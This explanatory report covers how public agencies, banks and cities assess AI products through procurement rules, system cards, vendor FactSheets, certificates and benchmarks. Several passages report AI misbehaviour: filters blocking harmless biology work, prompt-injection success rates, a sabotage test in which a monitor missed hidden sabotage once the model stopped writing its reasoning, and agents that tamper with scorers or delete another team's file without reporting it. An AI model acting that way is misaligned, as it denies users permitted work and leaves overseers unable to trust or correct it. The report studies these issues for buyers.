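M-26-04 supplements two broader memos that OMB issued on April 3, 2025, one on buying AI and the other on using it. Together, those two memos call for much more testing than M-26-04 does.

OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), or M-25-22, applies to solicitations issued from the end of September 2025. Agencies must test the products on offer, to the greatest extent practicable, before they choose one. The contract must also let them evaluate the product regularly afterwards, for example every quarter. For independent evaluations, agencies have to use data they define themselves, which should resemble the data in real use and be inaccessible to the vendor. A vendor with access to the test data could train its model on it and score well without the model being any better at the job. An agency may let the vendor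 run the tests, but it must monitor them closely and ask for enough detail to verify or reproduce the results, if practicable.

M-25-22 strongly encourages agencies to define the performance they want and measure vendors against it. It also encourages them to make a vendor meet performance standards before releasing a new version, or go back to the old version if the new one falls short. This would help with models that change after the contract is signed. Both recommendations come close to a threshold, but the agency decides whether to set a standard and what it should be.

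M-25-22 mostly covers the risks of a bad purchase: a product that does not work, loss of privacy, a vendor that trains on government data, and a system too expensive to switch away from. It exempts national security systems, AI that a contractor uses incidentally, and common commercial products with AI embedded in them, such as a word processor that suggests text. Like M-26-04, it contains no specific question about help with weapons or cyberattacks. An agency could add one, since the team planning the purchase has to draw up its own list of risks.

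The companion memo, M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Executive Office of the President, 2025), applies its strictest rules to "high-impact" AI. AI is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect matters such as civil rights, access to housing or credit, health, safety or critical infrastructure. This is a form of conditional approval, because an agency can use the same model for high-impact work in one office and for routine drafting in another, and only the first use triggers these rules.

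For a high-impact use, OMB requires agencies to test the AI before deployment in a way that reflects expected real-world outcomes. An agency without access to the model's code or data can query the service and observe the answers, or give the vendor test data and get the results back. The agency must also write an impact assessment that compares the expected benefits with its existing process and considers the effects of not using AI. The assessment is reviewed by someone in the agency who had no part in developing the system, and an official signs to accept the risk. The agency must then monitor the system, train staff, provide human oversight and, where appropriate, give the people affected a chance to appeal.

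The signature makes a named person responsible for the remaining risk, but OMB does not tell that person how much risk is acceptable. The memo requires a plan to stop using high-impact AI that is not performing "at an appropriate level", and lets the agency decide what that level is.

M-25-21 makes it harder for an agency to drop a safeguard quietly. The agency's chief AI officer can waive a requirement only after finding, in writing, that meeting it would increase risk overall or unacceptably impede critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days and recertify it every year, and the agency must publish a summary. Small, short pilots are exempt from the minimum practices if the chief AI officer certifies them. The rules for high-impact AI do not apply to the intelligence agencies, and none of the memo applies to national security systems.

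### The UK, the EU and Canada

British guidance leaves more to the buyer. The Office for AI's 2020 *Guidelines for AI procurement* advise central government departments to assess the risks and benefits before they buy and to avoid opaque algorithms. The AI Playbook of February 2025 gives more recent advice. The Government Digital Service's *Guidance for AI adoption* scheduled an April 2026 update to the playbook's section on buying AI.

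The UK Government's *PPN 02/24 (PCR 2015)*, a separate policy note, covers suppliers that use AI to write their bids or deliver their services. It states that buyers "may wish to consider" requiring a written declaration of any AI that suppliers are likely to use in delivering a service. *PPN 017 Improving transparency of AI use in procurement* updated the note for purchases begun on or after February 24, 2025, without changing the policy.

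British buyers can demand evidence from a trial. For a planned assistant on the government's website, companies applied to build prototypes under a 12-month contract worth £0, and the government said it would move to a paid national contract only if the pilots proved that the technology worked. A trial like this is a stronger test than any form a supplier fills in, although a small company may not be able to afford a year of unpaid work.

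In the EU, Article 53 of the AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give information to companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems. The information must give those companies a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the intended tasks, the acceptable use policy, the architecture, the licence, the technical means of integration, and the type and origin of the training data. The requirement has applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until August 2, 2027 to comply.

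Annex XII does not give a company building on a model the right to see test results, although developers of the most powerful models must evaluate them and document the results for regulators. The duty to inform does not cover buyers who only use a finished product. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt from this duty if they publish the weights and certain other information, unless the model is powerful enough to pose what the Act calls systemic risk. Public buyers in the EU can choose to add template clauses to their contracts.

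The Act requires more when a system is "high-risk", for example because an employer uses it to select job applicants. The provider must reduce the remaining risk to a level judged acceptable, and the instructions for use must state the system's accuracy and how it was measured. The buyer therefore receives an accuracy figure, although the law does not set the level it must reach. An amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed these duties to December 2, 2027 for some systems and August 2, 2028 for others, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review.

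Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making covers systems that help the federal government make decisions, so it doesn't apply to a chatbot that only drafts press releases. A department must complete a questionnaire, the Algorithmic Impact Assessment, before using a covered system, whether it built or bought the system. The answers place the system on one of four levels, from little or no impact to very high impact, partly according to how hard its effects would be to reverse. Higher levels require more safeguards, and at the top two a human must make the final decision. The directive also requires tests for unintended bias, but its levels don't set limits on how often a system may fail.

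### Banks

Banks face some of the most developed expectations among private buyers, because their supervisors were worried about suppliers and faulty models long before chatbots. In joint guidance on third parties issued in June 2023, US regulators expect a bank to investigate a supplier before signing and to monitor it for as long as the relationship lasts. The bank should examine the supplier's finances, security, subcontractors and ability to keep operating, and do so more closely when the activity is critical. This evidence is mostly documents and mainly covers vendor risk. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act has required banks to have audit rights and an exit plan when a technology supplier supports a critical function.

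The UK Prudential Regulation Authority's supervisory statement SS1/23, in effect since May 2024, covers the model itself. It applies to banks that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. A bank that buys a model should satisfy itself that the model has been validated to the bank's own standards, validate its own use of the model, and compare the model's performance with actual outcomes. The first step is difficult with a foundation model because the developer may not reveal enough about the training for outsiders to validate it. The bank then has to rely on tests of the model in its own work.

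SS1/23 also calls for the bank's board to decide how much model risk the bank will accept. The supervisor requires the bank to set this limit and can question it, but the bank chooses the level. Most of the government rules above have no equivalent requirement.

### Whether the rules ask only for paper

| Rule | Document | Test result | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| M-26-04 | Use policy, card and user resources | Optional bias and accuracy results | None |
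| M-25-22 | Vendor's testing procedures | Tests of offers where practicable, then regular evaluation | Encouraged, with the level left to the agency |
| M-25-21 | Signed impact assessment for high-impact uses | Tests before deployment | "Appropriate" performance, undefined |
| Energy Department letter | Impact assessment and model documentation | Validation before use | Expected in each solicitation, with no figure |
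| UK guidance | Optional declaration of AI use | Left to the buyer | None |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | Information for companies building on the model | None guaranteed to those companies | None |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Instructions for use | Declared accuracy | Risk "judged acceptable" |
| Canada's directive | Impact assessment | Bias tests | Impact levels that trigger safeguards |
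| UK bank supervision | Records of validation | Validation of the bank's own use | Risk appetite set by the board |

A common criticism of such rules is that they produce paperwork without limiting risk, and this is largely true of M-26-04. The law firm Crowell & Moring, in *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements*, calls the guidance relatively limited because it bars no particular model and only requires vendors to provide information. Models A and C from the previous section failed 4% and 0.5% of the time. If both vendors provide the four minimum items, the memo gives the agency no threshold for rejecting A. The criticism is less fair to the April 2025 memos, which require real tests, but an agency can still run a test without first deciding what result would stop the purchase.

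Buyers also need to be able to interpret the documents they request. A workshop report carried by WiredGov found that buyers rarely request model cards, largely because most procurement staff do not yet know how to read them. M-26-04 requires federal agencies to request the cards but does not provide the technical experts that agencies told GAO they lacked. The Federation of American Scientists found that agencies and vendors also struggle to determine when in a purchase to assess risk. The Energy Department's letter tells its own staff to finish the assessment before the solicitation, when it can still change what vendors have to offer.

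The best defence of the rules is that no government could set one acceptable failure rate for every use. Abbas and colleagues argue that the limit has to depend on the use. A limit loose enough for drafting press releases would not protect people whose benefits depend on a model, and a limit strict enough for benefits would ban a lot of useful software. Tools for the two jobs also fail in different ways, so a single rate would not measure the same thing for both.

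This is a good reason for OMB not to set the number, but agencies should still set their own. The Energy Department already expects a minimum accuracy threshold in each solicitation, and the British bank supervisor expects boards to set their own limits. OMB could likewise require agencies to state, for every high-impact purchase, the highest failure rate they will accept, what counts as a failure, and whether the limit applies before or after safeguards. Some agencies would choose badly, and a few would choose whatever figure their preferred vendor could meet. But the figure would be on record before the bids arrived, and other vendors and auditors could challenge it.

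A requirement of that kind would still depend on which uses agencies classify as high-impact, and they have some discretion in deciding. OMB lists access to employment among the matters that can make a use high-impact. But in August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human resources agency, advised that AI that helps evaluate job applicants is probably not high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). If agencies follow that advice, they can use a model to help assess applicants without the testing, independent review and signed acceptance of risk that M-25-21 would otherwise require.

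## Vendors' own documents and what they leave out

Most of the official rules call for buyers to collect documents that vendors write about their own products, mainly the model card, the system card and, for American cities and states, the FactSheet.

*Model Cards for Model Reporting*, a 2019 paper by Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, proposed that developers release a short document, called a model card, with each trained model. According to the abstract, as reproduced by Workroom Productions, the card would explain the model's intended uses and give separate test results for the groups the model might affect, such as people of different ages, sexes or skin types. This works well for a model with one job, because the developer can work out in advance which groups and conditions matter.

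A system card covers the whole product that reaches customers, including its filters and the rules on who gets access. OpenAI published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and Anthropic and OpenAI now release them with their major models. People use the terms "system card" and "model card" loosely. Neither document guarantees anything, and tairc's *Model Cards, System Cards, and Evaluation Reports* calls a model card "a structured disclosure, not a certification".

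The FactSheet is a form with 23 open-ended questions for AI vendors, on subjects such as training data, performance and intended use. The GovAI Coalition, which US state and local governments formed in 2023, wrote it starting from model cards and an earlier IBM factsheet. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) reports that hundreds of vendors and more than 300 public organizations have used it. The coalition keeps completed forms in a public registry that buyers can search.

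### Reading a system card as a buyer

Suppose the benefits office from the earlier example, which capped its error rate at 0.2%, is considering Claude and opens Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, dated September 1. The two are the same model with different safeguards. Anyone can buy Fable, which refuses certain tasks in fields such as biology and cybersecurity, while Anthropic gives direct access to Mythos only to people and organizations it has vetted. In November Anthropic released version 5.2 of both (*Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*, 2026), with a new card that has many of the same sections.

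The September card begins with catastrophic risks. Anthropic concludes that the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to develop a new one. It rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment (a model acting on aims its developer did not intend) as low, up from very low, after incidents during cybersecurity tests made the company less certain. These findings matter a great deal to the public, and any buyer that plans to let the model operate other software should read the part on misalignment. But they don't help the office predict how often a letter will give the wrong deadline for an appeal.

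The standard safety tests are a little closer to what the office needs. They cover requests related to Anthropic's usage policy, users' wellbeing, and bias. Anthropic calls the results mixed compared with the previous version's, so the office can't assume that a newer model is safer in every respect.

Anthropic ran these tests on Mythos, but the office would buy Fable. Fable has stronger filters, which is reassuring for dangerous requests. But the filters also stop some harmless work, and the Mythos results may not show how often. Anthropic acknowledges that Fable 5.1 will still block some harmless requests, less often than Fable 5 did at launch but more often than Claude Opus 5.

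A vendor's published average may not help much either. When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June, it reported in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that the filters passed queries on some topics to an older model in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. Suppose one session in 20 comes from a biology laboratory, and the filters trigger in 60% of those sessions but only 1% of the others. The overall rate is then about 4%, and a laboratory that relied on it would greatly underestimate how often the filters would affect its own work. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, wrote that the filters blocked a sometimes comically broad range of biology questions. He also noted that customers had to let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days. An organization that forbids this would have to reject the model however well it did on tests.

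Some results depend heavily on the test conditions. One figure that Digital Applied (2026) picked out from the June card for engineering teams concerns prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Attacks during coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Claude Opus 4.8, and the testers made 200 attempts per scenario. A buyer needs to check whether 0.41% is the success rate for a single attempt. If it is, and attempts are independent, an attacker who tries 200 times has about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once.

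In a sabotage test, a monitor that could read the model's written reasoning caught all the sabotage, but it missed 9.2% when the model stopped writing its reasoning out. A customer who doesn't run such a monitor can't rely on the first result.

A model's score also depends on the settings used in the test. Two days after publishing the June card, Anthropic corrected several mistakes, which it lists in the changelog of its *System Card* (2026). The original card said Fable 5 did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "max" effort, but the correct setting was "high". A customer who copied the original setting could have paid for extra computing and got a worse result. EvalEval's *Evaluation Cards*, a community project that collects test results, asks developers to disclose details such as the amount of reasoning allowed, the maximum answer length, and the version of the testing software.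 Without these details, a buyer can't tell whether a score applies to the way it will run the model.

Even a perfect system card could not include the office's own error rate, because Anthropic does not have the office's letter templates, case records or benefit rules. Anthropic also can't know how many mistakes the office's staff would catch, or how much a wrong letter would harm the person who receives it. If the office buys Claude through another company, that company may add instructions or filters that Anthropic never tested. The office can use the card to rule out a model with an obvious problem, but it has to measure the 0.2% itself.

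### Long documents with gaps

Cards from other leading developers have the same limits. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has, according to its contents list, about one page on hallucinations (made-up statements that the model presents as fact), 23 pages on alignment and 28 on how well people can monitor the model. Developers have good reasons to study alignment and monitoring, but most buyers of an office assistant would want the proportions reversed. The page on hallucinations covers the model's performance in cases that users had flagged. Such cases can show whether OpenAI has fixed known problems, but they are not a sample of ordinary requests, so a new customer can't assume it will see the same error rate.

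A buyer may also struggle to keep up with new cards. OpenAI followed that card, dated September 3, with *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) on October 7, *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on October 26 and *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on November 17. The tests also change between cards. The October 7 document includes a test, MentalHealthBench, that is missing from the September contents list, so a buyer can't use those cards to compare the September and October models on it. An organization that takes a year to approve a contract will probably need to read a new card before it signs.

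The cards' length is also a problem. Anthropic's June card ran to 319 pages. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, which turns 28 cards from nine developers into trading cards for comparison, puts the GPT-6 Astra card at 28,000 words. Even Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, skipped much of OpenAI's latest card. He wrote that a lot of the material has to be there in case something goes wrong, but looks exactly as readers would expect. Procurement staff who have never learned to read a model card are unlikely to know which parts they can skip.

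A long system card can still omit basic facts about a model. *Behold Mythos!* lists the size, architecture, training data and training methods of Anthropic's June models as undisclosed. Samadi (2026) argues in *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* that developers now answer to the public for a model partly through system cards and similar documents, even when the evidence that matters most to the decision remains unpublished.

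The best-known measure of these gaps is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which Stanford researchers have published since 2023. It scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, 2025), came out in December 2025 and covers 13 companies. It reports that the average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40.

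The scores before and after the fall are not directly comparable. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) explains that the researchers added indicators, raised the standard for several others, and scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney for the first time. The newcomers probably account for only part of the drop. According to Aigazine, the lowest score of any company was Midjourney's 14. Even if all four newcomers had scored 14, the other nine companies would have averaged only about 52. It is hard to tell how much of the rest of the drop comes from stricter indicators and how much from developers becoming more secretive.

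Scores vary much more between companies than over time. IBM scored 95 and Mistral 18, according to Aigazine. Wan found above-average scores among companies that sell mainly to businesses, developers of open models, and companies that had signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. Companies that prepared their own transparency reports also did better. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven such companies, including IBM, Google and OpenAI. The Stanford team wrote the reports for the other six, including Anthropic and Mistral. The companies that wrote their own may be more open, or they may just have known where to find the information.

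A buyer should not use the index as a safety ranking, since a developer can earn a high score by openly describing a dangerous model. The index also scored models, such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, that newer ones have since replaced. Its most useful finding for buyers is that developers tend to publish the results of capability and risk tests but disclose much less about how they ran the tests, whether outsiders took part, whether anyone could repeat the work, and whether the test questions had appeared in the training data. A buyer can therefore often find a test result in a large developer's card but may have no way to check it.

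### Cards for open-weight models

The card matters more for an open-weight model, because a buyer who downloads one may have no vendor to question. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) studied about two million models on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing open-weight models, and found that 67% had a card. The median card was 238 words long, less than a hundredth the length of OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra. Many of these models are small experiments or adapted copies that no organization would consider buying, so the median probably understates how well the models that compete for contracts are documented.

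Studies have also found gaps in what model cards contain. *Systematic analysis of 32,111 AI model cards* (2024) found that developers were much less likely to fill in some sections than others. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) reviews that study and related work, and concludes that cards concentrate on what developers care about, such as the model's details and training data, and are weak on limitations and evaluation. It also cites research that found a significant gap between the performance providers claimed and the performance others got when they used the models.

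More recent studies disagree about how often cards report performance. In the large collection behind *AdaQE-CG* (2026), developers wrote almost nothing about performance, safety or ethics, and the cards for language models were the least complete. But *AI Transparency Atlas* (2025) examined 100 cards and found that more than 90% included evaluation metrics, while only about 60% named unsuitable uses for the model. A card can name a metric without giving a buyer much useful information. The studies used different samples of cards and may have had different standards for counting a subject as covered.

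Buyers can treat a linked research paper as a rough sign of better documentation. *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness* (2026) found that documentation identified the training datasets for 65% of models with a linked paper, compared with 35% of those without one. But among models with both a linked paper and a named dataset, only 49% had documentation that described technical limitations.

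### What vendors write on FactSheets

Cities often buy from smaller companies that build products on someone else's model. Kuehnert and colleagues provide the best evidence of what vendors to local government disclose. They collected 39 FactSheets that vendors had submitted by October 2025, and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies for about 20 hours in total. The products ranged from chatbots to software that spots urban blight, so some may not have used a foundation model.

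Two of the researchers scored the forms separately and then settled their disagreements. They used a three-point scale from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit. A vendor got 1 for little or no relevant information, 2 for partial information and 3 for a substantive answer.

The vendors did best at explaining what their products were for and where they should not be used, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. They did much worse on training data, where 22 got the lowest score, ten the middle one and seven the top one. One vendor wrote that it had trained its model on "tens of thousands of images" but did not describe them. Another, with a middle score, had trained its building-permit review tool on old project files from city departments but did not name the cities, so a buyer could not tell whether those files resembled its own. Answers about governance were also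 sparse, and some vendors left the questions blank or provided broken links.

Of the 39, 21 reported no performance results. Eighteen of those 21 mentioned a metric, such as accuracy, but gave no number. (The paper also gives 22 as the number that got the lowest score for evaluation.) No vendor got the top score for performance metrics, which required stating the method, the results, who ran the tests, and when the vendor would repeat them. None of the reported evaluations used a public dataset, so an outsider could not repeat a test or run it on a competing product.

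Two vendors of chatbots for office staff gave answers that were of little use to a buyer. One claimed high accuracy, based on internal tests and customer feedback, and scored 1. The other reported that 79.5% of its chatbot's answers were correct and addressed the question, against a target of 90%, and scored 2. A city might well prefer the first vendor because its claim sounds better, even though the second disclosed more. The city also could not compare the 79.5% with a risk limit, because the second vendor did not describe the questions or how serious the mistakes were.

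Other vendors answered the question about performance by describing their products' benefits. One reported that its product cut the time to write a report by 70% to 90%. That figure would help a buyer score the product's usefulness, but it doesn't measure how many of the reports contained mistakes.

These results may be better than a typical buyer would get, since the vendors had all chosen to join an initiative that promotes disclosure. The scores also reflect the researchers' judgement of what counts as substantive. Because they measure only the vendors' answers, a vendor with a low score might have an excellent product.

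### Why the answers are so thin

Kuehnert and colleagues argue that people want the FactSheet to serve three purposes at once. Vendors use it to advertise, buyers want to assess products with it, and both hope it will start a conversation.

Vendors advertise on these forms because the registry is public and a form may be the first thing a city reads about a small company. One vendor wanted to "maximize the eyeballs" on its form. Some buyers encourage this. A finance specialist in a small city, for example, did not care how a product worked as long as it solved the problem. But other agency staff wanted to know where the training data came from and whether the vendor would train on the city's records. A vendor trying to attract customers has little reason to volunteer its failures, which are what these buyers most need to know.

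Vendors also feared that their information might reach competitors. Under American public records laws, anyone may be able to request what a company sends to a government, and one vendor warned that its answers "could get right into your competitor's hands". Several regarded their prompts and methods for adapting a model as their main competitive advantage. Small companies without legal staff were the most afraid.

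Trade secrecy is a good explanation for why vendors don't publish their methods, but a weaker one for why they leave out test results. A company can publish an error rate and describe the kinds of questions it asked without revealing how its product works. In many cases, it is more likely that the error rate is unflattering or that nobody has measured it.

The last obstacle is that many vendors build on other companies' models, such as GPT-4. These vendors told the researchers that they couldn't describe the training data because they had never seen it. Some described themselves as integrators and stressed that performance depends on the customer's data and prompts. Several participants suggested adding a list of common foundation models to the form so that vendors could select the one they use.

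A list would save time, but it would mostly send the city to the developer's documents. Those might include a long system card with tests of the underlying model and very little about its training data. They would not include a test of the product the city is about to buy, because the developer has never seen the vendor's prompts, databases or filters. The vendor has a reasonable excuse for not describing the training data, but much less for not testing its own product, which it can do without the developer's help.

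### Marketing or a place to start

Critics could fairly call much of what vendors write in these FactSheets marketing. One vendor promised to "revolutionize government operations", and many made general claims about safety and ethics while leaving out basic information. Such a form may be worse than none if an official files it and concludes that someone has checked the risks. Kuehnert and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They advise the coalition not to base a planned quality certification on FactSheets alone, and cities not to expect a form to support a rigorous technical evaluation.

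They still think the forms are useful, because a vague answer gives a buyer something to ask about. One vendor wrote that it managed bias through mandatory human review. A city could then ask who the reviewers are and what they check. Another wrote that poor results "totally depend on the use case", so the city could describe its own use and ask for results on it. A privacy specialist at one city recalled a vendor that gave an imperfect but honest answer because it trusted the city not to use the form as a trap. One vendor believed that sharing more with state and local governments had brought it better opportunities.

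This is a sensible way to use a weak document, but there is limited evidence that it works. The interviewees came from organizations already involved with the coalition or interested in evaluating AI, and the researchers did not measure how often follow-up questions produced better answers or changed a purchase. Asking good questions also takes time and expertise, which many public buyers lack. The conversation may never happen if an employee buys the product with a purchasing card. A city that has spent months building a friendly relationship with a vendor may also find it harder to turn that vendor down.

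Buyers can reduce these problems by deciding in advance how to handle missing answers. A city could reject the vendor, as the IT director in the earlier study did. A milder rule, written into the request for proposals, would require any vendor that leaves out its test results, or gives a number without describing the test, to let the city test the product before awarding the contract. Vendors could then keep their methods secret, and the city would not have to rely on their claims about how well the product works.

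## Certificates, outside tests and buyers' own trials

A buyer that doesn't want to rely on the vendor's claims can get evidence from other people or produce its own. Auditors mostly examine how the vendor runs its business, and outside testers examine how the model behaves on tasks they choose. To find out how the model behaves on the buyer's own work, the buyer usually has to run a trial.

### What auditors certify

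A SOC 2 report is one of the documents business buyers request most often. An accounting firm examines the vendor's controls (its rules and routines for running its systems) against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. Every report covers security, and the vendor can add subjects such as privacy or the accuracy of its data processing. For a Type 1 report, the auditor judges whether the controls were well designed on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, the auditor also checks that they worked over a period of months, for example by sampling former employees and confirming that the vendor closed their accounts. The auditor can complete either type of report without testing how the model responds to prompts.

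ISO/IEC 42001, an AI-specific international standard from December 2023, requires an organization to make people responsible for its AI systems, assess the risks and the effects on the public, and monitor the systems in use. An auditor checks that the organization does this. The standard doesn't set a maximum error rate, so an organization can earn the certificate with a model that often fails, as long as it has assessed the failures and decided what to do about them.

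US federal agencies can generally use a cloud service only if it is authorized under FedRAMP, the government's cloud security programme. Assessors check the service against a catalogue of security controls, with stricter requirements for more sensitive data. An agency learns from this which kinds of records it can put into the service, but not whether the model's answers will be correct.

AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents (models that carry out tasks by operating other software), is an exception. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a startup that also arranges insurance for agents, introduced it in 2025. Testers review the vendor's controls and also attack the agent itself, trying to make it leak data, invent facts or do something harmful. They repeat these tests while the certificate is valid.

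| Certificate | What the auditor examines | Tests of the model's behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| SOC 2 | Controls over security and any subjects the vendor adds | None required |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | How the organization manages its AI | Left to the organization, with no pass mark |
| FedRAMP | Security of a cloud service | Attempts to break into the service, not checks of its answers |
| AIUC-1 | Controls and the agent itself | Repeated attacks on the agent |

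Model A, which failed 4% of the time in the earlier example, could therefore run on a service with the first three certificates. The certificates are still useful because they cover vendor risks that a buyer can hardly test for itself. A city can send a chatbot a thousand questions, but it can't walk into the vendor's offices to see who has access to residents' records. It makes sense to require these certificates to address vendor risk, but to ignore them when judging how good the answers are.

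Buyers also need to check what a certificate covers. The vendor pays the auditor and decides which products to submit, so a company might have a certificate for its main service but not for the assistant it added last month. A developer's certificate doesn't cover a reseller's software either. In a SOC 2 report, the most useful parts for a buyer are often the lists of controls that failed and of controls the auditor assumed the customer would run.

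Buyers should ask for the AIUC-1 test report as well as the certificate, because the result applies to the agent as the vendor set it up for the test. The company behind the standard gains when more vendors get certified, but as an insurer it can also expect more claims if it certifies unsafe agents.

### Grades for refusing harmful requests

Published comparisons do test the models, but mostly for one kind of failure at a time. AILuminate, from the industry consortium MLCommons, measures how often a chatbot responds unacceptably to prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. The first version, released in December 2024, covers 12 kinds of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm, hate and unqualified medical or legal advice. MLCommons published 12,000 practice prompts and kept another 12,000 secret for official grading, so a developer can't simply train its model on the answers. Other AI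 models, trained to recognize violations, grade the responses.

The grades run from Poor to Excellent. A model is graded Excellent if it violates the rules in fewer than 0.1% of its responses. The other grades compare its violation rate with that of a reference system built from small open-weight models. A model is Very Good if its rate is less than half the reference rate, Good if it is between half and one and a half times that rate, and Poor if it is more than three times that rate. The violation rates of two Good models can therefore differ threefold. If the reference system violates the rules in 1% of its responses, one Good model might do so in 0.5% and another in 1.5%. A buyer who has set a maximum violation rate therefore needs to know the model's actual rate as well as its grade.

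The grade is most useful to an organization that plans to offer a chatbot to the public. It's much less useful to the benefits office, whose staff will ask for letters about housing payments rather than instructions for making a weapon. As with any cap on failures, a model could pass by refusing every request, so the buyer also needs to know how often it refuses harmless ones. MLCommons gets money from its members, including model developers, although the secret prompts limit how much a member could gain from that.

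Cloud providers publish safety scores too. In 2025 Microsoft began ranking models in its catalogue with public tests. One of them, HarmBench, measures how often a model complies with harmful requests. Another, WMDP, uses multiple-choice questions to measure knowledge that could help someone build biological, chemical or cyber weapons. A high WMDP score is bad for safety, but it may just mean that the model knows a lot of biology. Microsoft sells many of the models it ranks, and developers may have trained on the test questions, which are public. The scores are an easy way to spot a model that is far worse than the rest, but small differences between the leaders probably aren't meaningful.

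### How often models guess

For office work, a more relevant failure is a confident wrong answer. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test described in *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The original version had 6,000 difficult questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software. An automated system wrote them from authoritative sources, and each has one short answer, such as a date or a name. The model can't search the web or use other tools. It is told to answer only if it is confident, because not answering is better than being wrong.

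Another model then marks each answer as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. The firm calls its main measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

incorrect answers ÷ (partially correct + incorrect + not attempted).

The rate leaves out every question the model got right, so it measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one, not how often it is wrong overall.

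The current version has 3,000 questions, all private, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. Results from autumn 2026 vary widely. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) put the rate at 50% for Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon. In November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. The OpenAI and Anthropic models ran at maximum effort, the setting that lets them reason longest, and the Gemini models ran at high effort.

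A buyer could easily misread these numbers, because a model with a much lower hallucination rate can still give more wrong answers. Suppose one model answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly and guesses wrongly on 59% of the other 100, which makes 59 wrong answers. A second model answers only 400 correctly and guesses wrongly on 11% of the other 600, which makes 66. Artificial Analysis ranked GPT-6.2 Astra behind only Claude Fable 5.2 for the share of these questions answered correctly. But a high share of correct answers doesn't always make up for frequent guessing. In the 2025 results, GPT-5 tied for the highest accuracy, at 39%, but guessed wrongly on 81% of the rest, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly.

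Neither number predicts the benefits office's error rate. The benchmark's questions are deliberately hard, and the office would give the model the case file instead of asking it to recall obscure facts. But the tendency to guess when information is missing might carry over. If a file has no date for the original decision, a model that tends to guess may invent one and calculate an appeal deadline from it. The benchmark doesn't test for this, but the office can by including incomplete files in its own trial.

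Jackson and colleagues also found that models from three companies led in the six broad fields they tested, and they advise buyers to choose by use instead of by overall score. They see a role for models that have less knowledge but rarely guess, since such a model can look up an answer when it detects that it lacks one. They acknowledge a weakness in their own combined index, which subtracts wrong answers from right ones, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth out of 36.

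The original grader was Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which the researchers chose because it agreed with human graders more closely than the three alternatives they tried. That is a good reason, but it meant that one competitor's product graded everyone's answers. Artificial Analysis sells data products and works with some of the companies it ranks. In November 2026, for example, it launched a benchmark with Google DeepMind.

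### Agents that cheat

An agent that reads files, runs programs and changes records can fail in ways that a question-and-answer test won't reveal. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security firm launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. An agent cheats if, for instance, it tampers with the program that scores its work or crosses a boundary it should have respected. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store of software files. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this.

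Gray Swan ran 20 models through 25 scenarios in 11 simulated environments and repeated each variant five times. Each model's score is the share of runs in which it cheated, averaged over the scenarios. GPT-6.2 Astra cheated least, in 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 each cheated in 4.1%, the Gemini 4 models in between 8.0% and 19.5%, and the four open-weight models in between 16.6% and 44.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The margin of error for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so a buyer shouldn't use this score to choose between models with similar results, but the gap between the top and the bottom is too large to be due to chance.

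How often a model cheats on a customer's tasks depends on how many shortcuts the customer's systems offer and how well the customer has blocked them, so a score of 62.8% doesn't mean that the model would cheat on most of those tasks. The score is more useful as a warning about which models need close supervision. A company that plans to let an agent delete files should take it into account, but a company that only wants text summarized can mostly ignore it.

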